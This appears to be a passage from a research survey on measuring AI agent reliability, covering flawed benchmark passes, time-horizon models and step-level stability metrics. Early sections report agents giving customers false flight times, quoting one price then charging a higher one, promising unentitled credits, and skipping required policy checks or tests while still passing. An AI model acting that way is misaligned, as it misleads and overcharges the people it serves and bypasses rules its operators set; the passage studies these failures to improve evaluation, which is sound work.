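A false statement to a customer does not change the database that τ-bench checks. In one airline run, Kimi made the right change to a booking but told the customer that a flight left at 5 p.m., when the tool had returned 11 p.m. In another run, Mistral quoted $69 for an upgrade, got the customer's agreement and charged $209. The database was correct because $209 was the real price.

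A run can also pass because one failure keeps another from taking effect. In one run, Mistral agreed to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow it to cancel, and promised the customer a $100 certificate they weren't entitled to. The conversation ended before Mistral could do either, so the database stayed unchanged, as the task required, and the run passed.

An agent can also skip a required check and be right by chance. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who says they booked a flight that morning and wants to cancel it. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and some agents cancel without looking up the booking date. If the customer is telling the truth, the result is the same as if the agent had checked.

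To find such cases, they turned the airline policy into code that lists the information an agent needs before each change to the database. A second program then checked whether an earlier lookup in the run had supplied that information. Across six models, between 8% and 17% of the runs that changed the database reached the correct final state without a required lookup. The share among successful runs must be higher, because these percentages also count failed runs in the total. Models with more open policy violations did not clearly skip more checks.

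*PolicyGuide* (2026) counted individual changes instead of runs. In an ordinary agent's successful runs, 25.4% of changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks lacked a required lookup. *MANTRA* (2026) tested agents on written procedures and recorded 10,895 failed checks. Missing calls accounted for 76% of these failures, so agents skipped required steps much more often than they took them in the wrong order.

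How often a skipped check causes an error depends on the customers. An agent that never looks up the booking date will wrongly cancel a ticket whenever a customer misremembers the date or lies about it. If nearly all the test customers give the correct date, the agent's success rate and pass^n will both still be high.

### Whether flawed passes are less stable

As that agent shows, a flawed pass is evidence about the quality of a decision, and the agent may make the same decision every time. Opus 4.6 seems to have repeatedly skipped testing on one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. It passed six times, each time with a fix of at most eight steps and no test. The models averaged about five attempts per task, so these six were probably all or nearly all of its attempts. It apparently passed consistently without testing.

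Cao and colleagues' totals show that an agent can also pass a task in every run but commit violations in only some of them. GPT-5 passed 58% of the retail tasks in all four runs, but only 24% in all four without a violation. So on 34% of the tasks, it passed all four runs but committed a violation in at least one. It passed 92% of the tasks at least once and 87% at least once without a violation, so on 5% of the tasks every pass included a violation. Even if all of those were among the 34%, that leaves at least 29% of the tasks on which GPT-5 passed every run and committed violations in some runs but not others.

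Mistral also passed some retail tasks in all four runs with a violation each time. On 48% of the tasks (84 − 36), it succeeded at least once but never without a violation. It passed 38% of the tasks (84 − 46) in some runs but not all. Even if the second group falls entirely within the first, that leaves at least 10% of the tasks that Mistral passed four times, always with a violation. The violation may have differed from run to run, however, and an inconsistent judge would also make violations appear to vary between runs.

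These results don't establish whether agents pass a task less often when their passes are flawed. If GPT-5's violations were spread at random over its retail successes, it would have passed about 17% of the tasks four times without a violation (0.58 × 0.734^4). The actual figure is 24%, so the violations are concentrated. GPT-5 may commit them repeatedly on certain tasks, or it may commit fewer on the tasks it always passes. The second explanation would mean that flawed passes are associated with unstable success, but we can't tell from the totals which explanation is right.

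*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a second model that enforced the required checks in every run. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass^4 on 50 airline tasks from 48% to 60% but barely changed its success rate, which suggests that irregular checking causes some instability.

For coding, Sahoo and colleagues found no correlation (r = 0.00) between the share of failed runs on a task and the average score of its passes. With only 47 tasks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.29 to 0.29. The data also pool eight models, so strong models may have passed a task cleanly while weak ones failed it. A better test would take one model and one task at a time, set aside a passing run, and compare the success rate of the remaining runs when that pass was lucky with the rate when it was solid. Sahoo and colleagues have released the scored runs, so other researchers could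 do this without rerunning any agents.

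## How errors at single steps add up over longer tasks

On a longer task, an agent has more chances to make a mistake that it can't repair. A success rate measured on short tasks usually overestimates the success rate on long ones. The simplest way to estimate the difference is to assume that the risk of such a mistake stays the same throughout a task.

### The constant-risk model

The research organisation METR rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It mostly measures this length by paying skilled professionals to do the tasks and timing them, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each agent, METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

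Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each minute of human work carries the same risk of a fatal error. If H is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/H).

H works like a half-life. Each additional H of task length halves the chance of success. Doubling the length of a task squares that chance, so an agent that completes one day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. As in the ten-step example, only errors that the agent fails to repair count.

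If an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, the longest task on which it reaches a success rate q is H · ln q / ln 0.5, where H is its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. For H = 27 hours, the formula gives about 8.7 hours at 80% success, 4.1 hours at 90% and 23 minutes at 99%.

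Measured 80% horizons have tended to be shorter than a constant risk of failure would predict. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that they were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas constant risk would make them 3.1 times shorter. At the measured ratio, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 6.8 hours.

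The ratio depends on the fitted curve, though. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. Doubling the 80% horizon would reduce a fivefold gap to 2.5-fold, which is smaller than the constant-risk model predicts. The 23 minutes can't be compared with a measured figure, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

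### Whether the risk changes during a task

Ord later withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second parameter, k, to the curve:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k).

As the task goes on, the risk stays constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the 27-hour agent's 80% horizon would be 4.1 hours and its 99% horizon would be under a minute and a half. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

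A curve of success rate against task length combines different tasks, and mixing easy and hard ones can make a constant risk of failure per hour look like a falling one. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are hard and half are easy. The agent's chance of success halves with each additional hour of task length on the hard tasks, and with every ten hours on the easy ones. The agent then succeeds at 72% of one-hour tasks, 56% of two-hour tasks and 29% of eight-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, a 72% success rate at one hour would drop to 7% at eight hours. The risk seems to fall because most of the successes on long tasks come from easy tasks, even though it is constant within each task.

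Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like METR's, however precise, can't rule out a risk that rises within each task. Repeated runs can help detect such a rise. If the risk on each task is constant, succeeding at a task in both of two runs (pass^2) is as likely as succeeding once at a similar task twice as long. In the example, pass^2 on the one-hour tasks is 56%, the same as the success rate on the two-hour tasks. If pass^2 matches the success rate on tasks less than twice as long, that suggests a rising risk.

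In METR's public data, Zhao found no clear evidence that the risk falls for any model. For each of the five strongest models in the older release, including o3 and GPT-5, pairs of runs from separate batches suggested that it rises. Results from the newer release were less consistent, and none of its ten strongest models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

The estimates point this way because repeated runs of the same task often have the same outcome. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had succeeded half the time on every task, its pass^2, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed, would be 25%. With the split METR found, and an average success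 rate of 50% on the mixed third, it is at least about 42%.

Human time may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent, as Zhao points out, so that agreement doesn't have to come from a risk that rises during the run. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for the models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

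### The same task at every length

Lengthening a task without changing what each step requires can show how the risk changes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with simple addition in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up the word's number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so the test isolated execution.

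They measured task accuracy and turn accuracy. Task accuracy is the share of runs without any mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest addition is correct, even if the model started from a wrong total. Turn accuracy therefore measures each decision separately from earlier mistakes.

All but the two smallest of the models first tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of the runs would still have been free of mistakes after 15 turns. Instead, accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on.

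A model's accuracy could fall during a long task simply because the history gets longer, or because the model's own mistakes in that history lead to more mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, smaller models were less accurate than at the start, while very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 remained nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell for the large models too. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and also report it in more realistic agent benchmarks, including GAIA.

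Unlike models that don't reason before they answer, Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors had no effect. Removing earlier turns from the history helped the models that don't reason first.

Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even very large models failed beyond about six numbers when they didn't write out any reasoning. These results are for models from 2025 and cover only one kind of step. Ignoring earlier answers works in this test because each turn needs only the last total and a new number. A coding agent can't ignore its earlier mistakes so easily, because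 they are in the files it has to build on.

### Longer tasks in three kinds of work

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou studied task length in more ordinary work. They ran ten models with downloadable weights on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a human would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. They used two scaffolds and three attempts per task, and recorded 23,392 runs.

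The paper defines its reliability decay curve as pass^k in each task-length band, but the curves it plots show the success rate. With the simpler scaffold, the average success rate was 76.3% in the shortest band and 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% in successively longer ones. The paper also reports partial credit, the weighted share of a task's parts that the agent completed. Between the shortest and longest bands, partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software tasks but barely changed in document work, from 0.74 to 0.71.

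The number of decisions explains part of this contrast. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because most of the human time goes into reading. A software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. If we count the agent's steps instead of human minutes, the constant-risk model would predict only a small decline in document work, because longer tasks add so few decisions.

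The success rates reported by Khanal and colleagues don't show that the risk of failure at each step generally rises with task length, although they conclude that success falls faster than a constant risk would predict because agents persist in their errors. They assume that tasks in the third band have about four times as many steps as those in the first, so they raise the short-task success rate to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B, the predicted rate is 33% and the actual rate was 22.2%. But the same calculation for all ten models shows that eight did better than predicted. DeepSeek V3, for example, succeeded at 84.8% of these tasks, compared with a predicted 74%.

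Early failures are also cited as a sign of persistent errors. GLM-4.5 Air failed to finish the first part of the task in 1% of runs in the shortest band and 25% in the longest. But a run that ends before the first part is done hasn't had much time to accumulate errors. The long tasks may have been harder from the start, and some runs may have hit the limit on how much text a model could process per run.

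### What the variance measure adds

The study also reports a variance amplification factor, which is the variance in success rates across tasks in the two longer bands divided by the variance in the two shorter ones. The four strongest models had factors of 2.37 to 2.60, and the two weakest had 0.42 and 0.26. Khanal and colleagues call high variance a sign of capability, because a weak model fails nearly all long tasks and so its success rates vary little. They advise choosing models with both a high success rate on long tasks and a high amplification factor.

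Most of this follows from the success rates. A pass-or-fail result with an average of p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. The last column of the table shows the factor calculated from the two success rates alone.

| Model | Success on shorter tasks | Success on longer tasks | Reported factor | Factor from success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
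| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The advice to prefer a high factor can also be wrong. A model that succeeded at 94% of both the shorter and the longer tasks would have a factor of about 1 and would clearly be better than any model in the table.

Khanal and colleagues are right that a high factor doesn't mean an agent is unstable. But the factor describes differences between tasks, so it also doesn't show that the agent gets consistent results when it repeats the same task.

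### Building on earlier work

In most long projects, each stage has to work with what the agent produced before. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents under this condition with 26 coding tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 rounds in total. Each round adds or changes requirements, and the agent continues in the same files. Automated tests then check every requirement that still applies. If any test fails, the attempt ends and the remaining rounds score zero.

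Across 13 agents, the pass rate fell below half its first-round level by round 5. Shen, Chen and colleagues also tested each round separately, starting from a correct version of the earlier work. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 78.9% of these single rounds, the highest share of any agent. On whole tasks, where it had to build on its own files, it received only 44.0% of the credit, even though a round counted if any of four attempts reached and passed it. Claude Opus 4.7 passed slightly fewer single rounds (76.7%) but scored 54.0% on whole tasks.

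Shen, Chen and colleagues take the large gap as evidence that following isolated instructions isn't enough to keep a growing project working. But some gap would appear anyway, because one failure cancels all later credit. If Opus 4.6 had a 78.9% chance of passing each round of a nine-round task, a single attempt would earn 37% of the credit on average. Four independent attempts would raise this to 74%, but it would stay at 37% if all four always failed in the same round. The actual figure is 44.0%, which could mean that the agent's own files are harder to work with than the correct ones, or that the agent tends to fail at the same requirements in each attempt.

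A constant risk of failure per round could explain the drop by round 5 as well. If each round's pass rate were 78.9% of the previous round's, the pass rate in round 5 would be 39% of the first-round level.

### Differences that a short test can't detect

The addition test shows how a tiny difference between two models grows. If the risk was the same for every number, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 2,000. Their expected success rates are then:

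| Numbers to add | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 60% |
| 2,176 | 80% | 32% |

With ten numbers per run, an evaluator would need about 2,800 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a thousand numbers per run, 28 runs would be enough. Both tests involve about 28,000 additions per model, so longer runs don't reduce the total work if the risk of error per addition is constant. But few benchmarks run a short task thousands of times, and both models would look perfect over a few hundred short runs.

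A perfect score on short tasks is weak evidence of success on long ones. If an agent passes a ten-step task 100 times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. On a task made of 100 such pieces, its success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 100%. In *Beyond pass@1*, GLM-4.5 Air and MiniMax M2.5 were one percentage point apart on the shortest tasks, well within the margin of error, but on the longest ones GLM succeeded 66.7% of the time and MiniMax 82.8%.

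More short runs would make the estimate more precise, but they can't reveal a risk that appears only later in a run. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn of the addition task, but most of its runs contained a mistake by turn 15. Evaluators couldn't have predicted this from one-turn tests, however many they ran. Results from short tasks predict performance on a long task only if the long task consists of similar steps and the agent handles them equally well when its history is long and contains its own mistakes. An evaluator can test the second condition as Sinha and colleagues did, by giving the agent a long history with a known share of errors and checking its next decision.

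## Proposed measures of how stable single decisions are

To measure the stability of a decision directly, an evaluator saves the agent's history up to that point, samples the next action m times without executing any of the samples, and groups equivalent actions.

There are two simple ways to summarize the groups. One is the share of answers in the largest group. The other is the probability that two answers drawn at random agree,

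Σ cₖ(cₖ − 1) / (m(m − 1)),

where cₖ is the number of answers in group k. If 12 of 16 answers look up Mei Davis's order and 4 ask her for the order number, the largest group has 75% of the answers, and two random answers agree 60% of the time. The second figure is right on average even with two samples. The first is too high when there are few samples, and with a single sample it is always 100%.

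### How many samples a decision needs

Suppose an agent takes its most common action with probability p. The probability that it takes that action 16 times in a row is p^16, which is 44% if p is 95% and 3% if p is 80%. Sixteen identical actions are therefore good evidence against a p of 80%, but at the usual 95% confidence level they are compatible with any p above 83%. Ruling out values below 95% takes 59 identical actions, and ruling out values below 99% takes 299.

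At 16 samples per step, a run of 20 steps needs 320 samples. If all 320 match the recorded actions, they are more informative about the whole run than about any one step. The chance of this result is P^16, where P is the product of the 20 steps' probabilities of a match, so P is probably at least 83%. If the environment always responds in the same way, P is also the chance that the agent repeats the entire run. An agent with 95% agreement at every step would repeat it only 36% of the time.

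Each sample is one decision, so drawing 320 of them takes far less compute than running the 331 continuations used for an average prefix value curve, although the model has to process the history for each sample.

### Who decides that two actions are equivalent

The result depends on how the evaluator groups the answers. A program can compare tool calls, but it will find too much agreement if it compares only tool names. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, reports that its measures missed differences in the content of commands and in optional settings.

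A language model can also judge each pair of actions. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, tested GPT-4.1 as the judge on 2,640 pairs of tool calls. Its verdicts matched a plain comparison of tool names and arguments about 98% of the time, so the judge adds little for tool calls. It is more useful for messages to a customer, which can be worded in many ways. A person also checked 30 pairs and agreed with the judge on 29.

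The judge labelled all 695 pairs of calls to different tools as contradictory. That is too strict for lookups whose order doesn't matter, as in Mei Davis's refund. Comparing the state of the database after each action would not fix this, because two lookups leave the database unchanged but can give the agent different information. As with the path measures, someone who knows the task has to decide whether two calls contradict each other. An evaluator can report agreement under both a strict and a lenient rule to show how much the result depends on the rule.

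### Two runs from the same history

Abichandani and colleagues propose a measure, Recursive Semantic Divergence, that accounts for what happens after the next action. They adapted it from *bisimulation*, a way of deciding whether two states in reinforcement learning are equivalent. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same immediate reward and lead with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. In a symmetrical maze with one exit in the middle, two opposite corners look different but are bisimilar. A bisimulation metric turns this equivalence into a distance by adding the difference in immediate reward to the discounted distance between the states that follow.

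Agents rarely get a reward at each step, so Abichandani and colleagues replaced the difference in reward with the disagreement d between two actions. It is 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the judge can't tell. They then start two independent runs from one history s and add up the disagreements:

U(s, s) = E[Σ γᵗ · d(aₜ, a′ₜ)].

With γ set to 0.8, a contradiction adds 1 to the score at the first step, 0.8 at the second and 0.64 at the third. The highest possible score is 5.

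A low U guarantees a stable next decision. Actions from different groups disagree by at least 0.5, so the chance that two samples fall into different groups is at most twice the disagreement at the first step. U is at least as large as that disagreement, so this chance is at most 2U. The largest group must therefore have a share of at least 1 − 2U, or 80% when U is 0.1.

A high score is harder to interpret, because only the first pair of actions is certain to come from the same history. After two runs diverge, the measure keeps comparing their actions step by step. If one run books a hotel and then a flight, and the other does the reverse, both pairs count as contradictions. So an agent that varies at one step and then behaves completely predictably on each branch can get a high score.

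Starting new runs from every history would take a lot of compute, so Abichandani and colleagues trained a small network to predict U from the text of a history in one pass. They also used the score as a reward to train small Qwen models to behave more consistently. For a 7-billion-parameter model, disagreement between runs fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of everyday tool use, but stayed at about 0.87 on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Even at 0.317, the formula guarantees only that the most common action has a share of at least 37%.

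### Rewording the task

Raj and colleagues change the task slightly instead of holding the history fixed. They reword the instructions, translate them into another language and back, or alter the environment without changing the agent's goal. They then compare the types of action and their order across whole runs, using the same two path measures as Rabanser and colleagues.

Runs also differ when nothing has changed, so a comparison between the original and the altered task needs a baseline. Raj and colleagues propose the statistic

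MMD² = (average similarity among original runs) + (average similarity among altered runs) − 2 × (average similarity between the two kinds).

If all three averages are 0.6, the statistic is 0, meaning the change had no visible effect on the agent's path. If the similarity between the two kinds drops to 0.4, the statistic rises to 0.4. An agent that takes a different path every time can still score 0, so the statistic measures sensitivity to the change, not stability.

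In one test on SWE-bench Verified, Raj and colleagues moved the bug report into an issue tracker that the agent had to query. GPT-5-mini's runs scored 0.970 for the types of action and 0.584 for their order. They conclude that the agent chooses the right tools but struggles to sequence them. The scores don't establish this, because an agent that does nearly everything through one command-line tool will use its tools in the same proportions whatever commands it types. A different order of actions may also work just as well.

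They also weight differences by position. When late actions counted more, GPT-5-mini's order score in this test rose from 0.584 to 0.736, so its runs differed mostly near the beginning. For Kimi-K2 on a set of database tasks, the score fell from 0.431 to 0.358 because the runs differed more towards the end. Late differences are often more worrying, since agents usually gather information first and make changes afterwards.

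Altering the task can reveal a weakness that resampling from ordinary histories would not. When function descriptions specified XML instead of the usual JSON, Kimi-K2 wrote malformed XML and its accuracy fell to 0.1%, even though its decisions could be perfectly stable in either format.

### A right answer at every step

All of these measures can be computed without knowing which action is right. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) used five simulated environments that supply a reference action in every state. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, chooses one of the available actions and gives a probability for each, without writing any text.

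The reference action comes from an expert program or an exact calculation, and it is recomputed for whatever state the model has reached. This matters after a mistake, when the original plan may no longer apply. *Step accuracy* is the share of steps at which the model chose the reference action. Calibration compares accuracy with the model's stated confidence. Deußer and colleagues sort the N decisions into 15 bins by the probability of the chosen action and calculate

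ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of decisions in bin b. A model that is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, and likewise at every other level, scores 0.

Blackjack shows how much a success rate can leave out. Jev won 42.6% of 5,000 hands, the same share as a simple strategy that never risks going over 21. But Jev made the best choice in 90.0% of its decisions, compared with 68.6% for the simple strategy. Perfect play won only 44.0% of the hands, since the cards largely decide the outcome. Jev's confidence was also informative, as it was right in 99.9% of the cases where it gave an action a probability of at least 0.9.

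The figures are harder to interpret in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Jev completed 35.1% of the tasks with a step accuracy of 17.9%. The expert program searches for objects in a fixed order, so an agent that looks in another cupboard first gets no credit for that step, even if the choice was reasonable. Step accuracy is therefore a lower bound on decision quality where several actions are equally good.

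Averages over a run can also hide where the decisions go wrong. In BabyAI-Text, where the agent moves around a grid, Jev chose the reference action on 52% of first steps but only 7% of steps from the seventh onwards. It often kept walking into an object or wall that blocked its way.

Jev's requests for all five environments cost about one dollar. Building an environment where the right action is known is the expensive part. Deußer and colleagues ran each request only once, so they measured the quality of Jev's decisions but not their stability. They could measure both by repeating the requests.

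### Forks with opposite answers

For longer professional work, defining the right answer at a few important points is more practical. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with 97 tasks from industrial quality control. The agent has to check whether its data are good enough before it moves on to the next analysis. For 40 of these decisions, the benchmark has versions with different data, so that continuing is right in one and wrong in another.

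In one task, inspectors judge circuit boards by eye. Their agreement with the correct answers must reach a kappa of 0.60 for the reject counts to be reliable. Kappa is 0.46 at first and 0.55 after the company rewrites its criteria, so the agent should stop and recommend a different kind of inspection. All 13 agents calculated both values correctly but then analyzed the reject counts anyway.

Peng and colleagues found the same tendency across the benchmark. At the paired forks, the agents were right 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% when they should not have. No agent got more than 7 of the 40 forks right in every version.

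They also ran each task three times and counted how often an agent followed the entire correct route. Depending on the agent, at least one run was correct on 23% to 37% of the tasks, and all three were correct on 10% to 29%. Requiring three correct runs is a strict test of repeated good decisions, because an agent that is right 90% of the time at each of three independent forks would complete all three runs correctly only 39% of the time (0.9⁹).

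The results also depend on the definition of a mistake. The scoring program counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent doesn't rely on it. In the circuit-board task, for example, GPT-6 Astra warned that the inspections were unreliable and called its later figure descriptive. In a sample of 40 decisions where the agent should not have continued, experts judged the agents right about 50% of the time, while the program scored them right 17% of the time.

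### Runs that never reach the decision

A failed run may say nothing about a decision because the agent never got far enough to make it. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, studied this with simulated security tasks. In one of them, the agent has to find a generated value, complete some other actions and then use the value. For a task that can't be solved without the value,

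Pr(success) = Pr(finds the value) × Pr(success, given that it found the value).

Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in only 6 of 15 runs and succeeded in 5 of those 6. Its overall success rate, 5 of 15, therefore makes its memory look worse than these 6 runs suggest. Six runs are too few for a precise estimate, since 5 out of 6 is compatible with a true rate from 36% to almost 100%. They are also a selected group, because the agent may find the value more often in easier versions of the task.

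Shao and colleagues then tested why the agent missed the value. In a larger experiment, they sent it either a message explaining which services used which protocol or an uninformative message of the same length. The agent found the value in 83 of 87 runs with the explanation, compared with 57 of 87 matched runs without it. Across all conditions, 205 of the 210 runs that found the value succeeded. The same explanation had the opposite effect on the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, so a diagnosis for one model may not apply to its successor.

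This method helps an evaluator choose which histories to save, but it doesn't measure stability or the quality of each step. If every sample starts just after the agent has found the value, each one tests the ability in question, and the evaluator avoids comparing runs that reached that point in different ways.

### More samples or more histories

An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose between sampling a few decisions many times and sampling many decisions a few times. The framework of Milletarì and Kundu, which they developed for the results of whole runs, helps with this choice. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

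(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M,

where ρ is the agent's success probability on a task and τ² is the variance of ρ between tasks. More runs shrink only the second term, which comes from luck within each task. More tasks shrink both.

Suppose the success probabilities average 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 50 tasks, the standard error is 7.1 points for one run per task and 4.5 for 16 runs. Even unlimited runs would only lower it to 4.2, while doubling the number of tasks at 16 runs each gives 3.2. (These figures apply to conclusions about other tasks of the same kind. If only these 50 matter, the term for differences between tasks drops out.)

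The same reasoning applies to single decisions, with saved histories replacing tasks and agreement replacing success. Suppose an agent always takes the same action at half of all histories and chooses evenly between two actions at the other half. Two samples from the same history then agree 75% of the time on average. If an evaluator takes 16 samples at each of 20 histories, the estimate of that average has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. Spreading the same 320 samples over 160 histories, with two at each, lowers the standard error to 3.4 points. The histories should come from many different runs, because neighboring steps of one run are not independent.

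Two samples per history are too few to show which decisions are unstable. If an agent is equally likely to choose either of two actions, two samples will match half the time, but 16 samples will almost never all match. An engineer who wants to repair a particular step therefore needs 16 samples.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What stays fixed | What it compares | Right answer needed | Main cost |
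|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling from a saved history | The complete history | Next actions | No | 320 decisions for 20 steps with 16 samples each |
| Abichandani and colleagues | The starting history | Actions at the same position in two runs | No | Repeated runs, a judge and a trained network |
| Raj and colleagues | The purpose of the task | Types and order of actions | No | Several runs of each version of a task |
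| Deußer and colleagues | The rules of the environment | Chosen and reference actions | Yes, in every state | Building the environment |
| Peng and colleagues | The position in the workflow | Choices at forks and complete routes | Yes, at every fork | 291 runs per agent, plus writing the tasks |
| Shao and colleagues | The task and its generated values | Progress before and after a checkpoint | Yes, for the checkpoint and the result | 276 runs for the larger experiment |
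| Milletarì and Kundu | The task | Results of repeated runs | Yes, for the final result | Repeated runs on many tasks |

### Consistently wrong agents

The main objection to rewarding sameness is that an agent can make the same mistake every time. Resampling, Recursive Semantic Divergence and the Bangalore measures would all give such an agent a perfect score for stability. Abichandani and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which may have affected their training. On one τ²-bench task, the agent became more consistent after training by failing more often: the spread between runs fell, but average progress also fell, from 0.375 to 0.125.

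They argue that their method avoided a general collapse into consistent failure because the agent was reasonably competent at the start. They also tried adding a reward for progress, which made the results more variable. Two of the three mixtures raised the success rate from 25.0% to 26.6% and 29.7%, but with only 64 runs each, these differences may be due to chance.

Comparing an agent's decisions with a reference action reveals mistakes that the agent makes consistently. On a slippery version of FrozenLake, Jev moved right or down, towards the goal, in all but two of 4,354 decisions. At about half of those steps, moving left or up would have been a best choice because it would have kept the agent from sliding into a hole. Jev could score highly on a measure of how often it repeats its choices, but its step accuracy was 29.9%, barely above the 28.0% for random moves.

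Grading each decision against a right answer can still overrate an agent if the right answer is usually the same. In DMAIC-Bench, continuing is correct at 248 of the 300 graded decisions, so an agent that always continued could be right 83% of the time. That agent would get at least one version of each of the 40 paired forks wrong. Checkpoint analysis and the hierarchical framework count successful runs, so they also give no credit for consistent failure, but they can miss a bad decision in a run that succeeds.

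Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, come closest to measuring preference and correctness together at a fixed history. They saved 116 states from ALFWorld in which the agent stood at its destination with an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool. Jev gave an average probability of 63.8% to putting the object down immediately and 14.6% to actions towards the missing step. When they removed the placement from the goal and left the history unchanged, the first probability fell to 2.5% and the second rose to 77.6%. Jev could therefore identify the missing step, but favoured the easier part of the goal when the goal included both.

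Reading the probabilities takes one request per state instead of 16. This works for models like Jev, but a model that reasons before it acts may choose different actions depending on its reasoning, so an evaluator still has to sample it. An agent that always takes its most probable action would repeat the same mistake in many of these states, even though its probabilities are split among several actions.

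Where the right action is known, an evaluator can use the same 16 samples to measure both stability and quality. Knowing both helps the engineer choose a remedy. If an agent is right 75% of the time at a step, a majority vote over three samples raises this to 84%. If it chooses the same wrong action in all 16 samples, voting will almost certainly not help, and the engineer has to change the instructions, the tools or the model.
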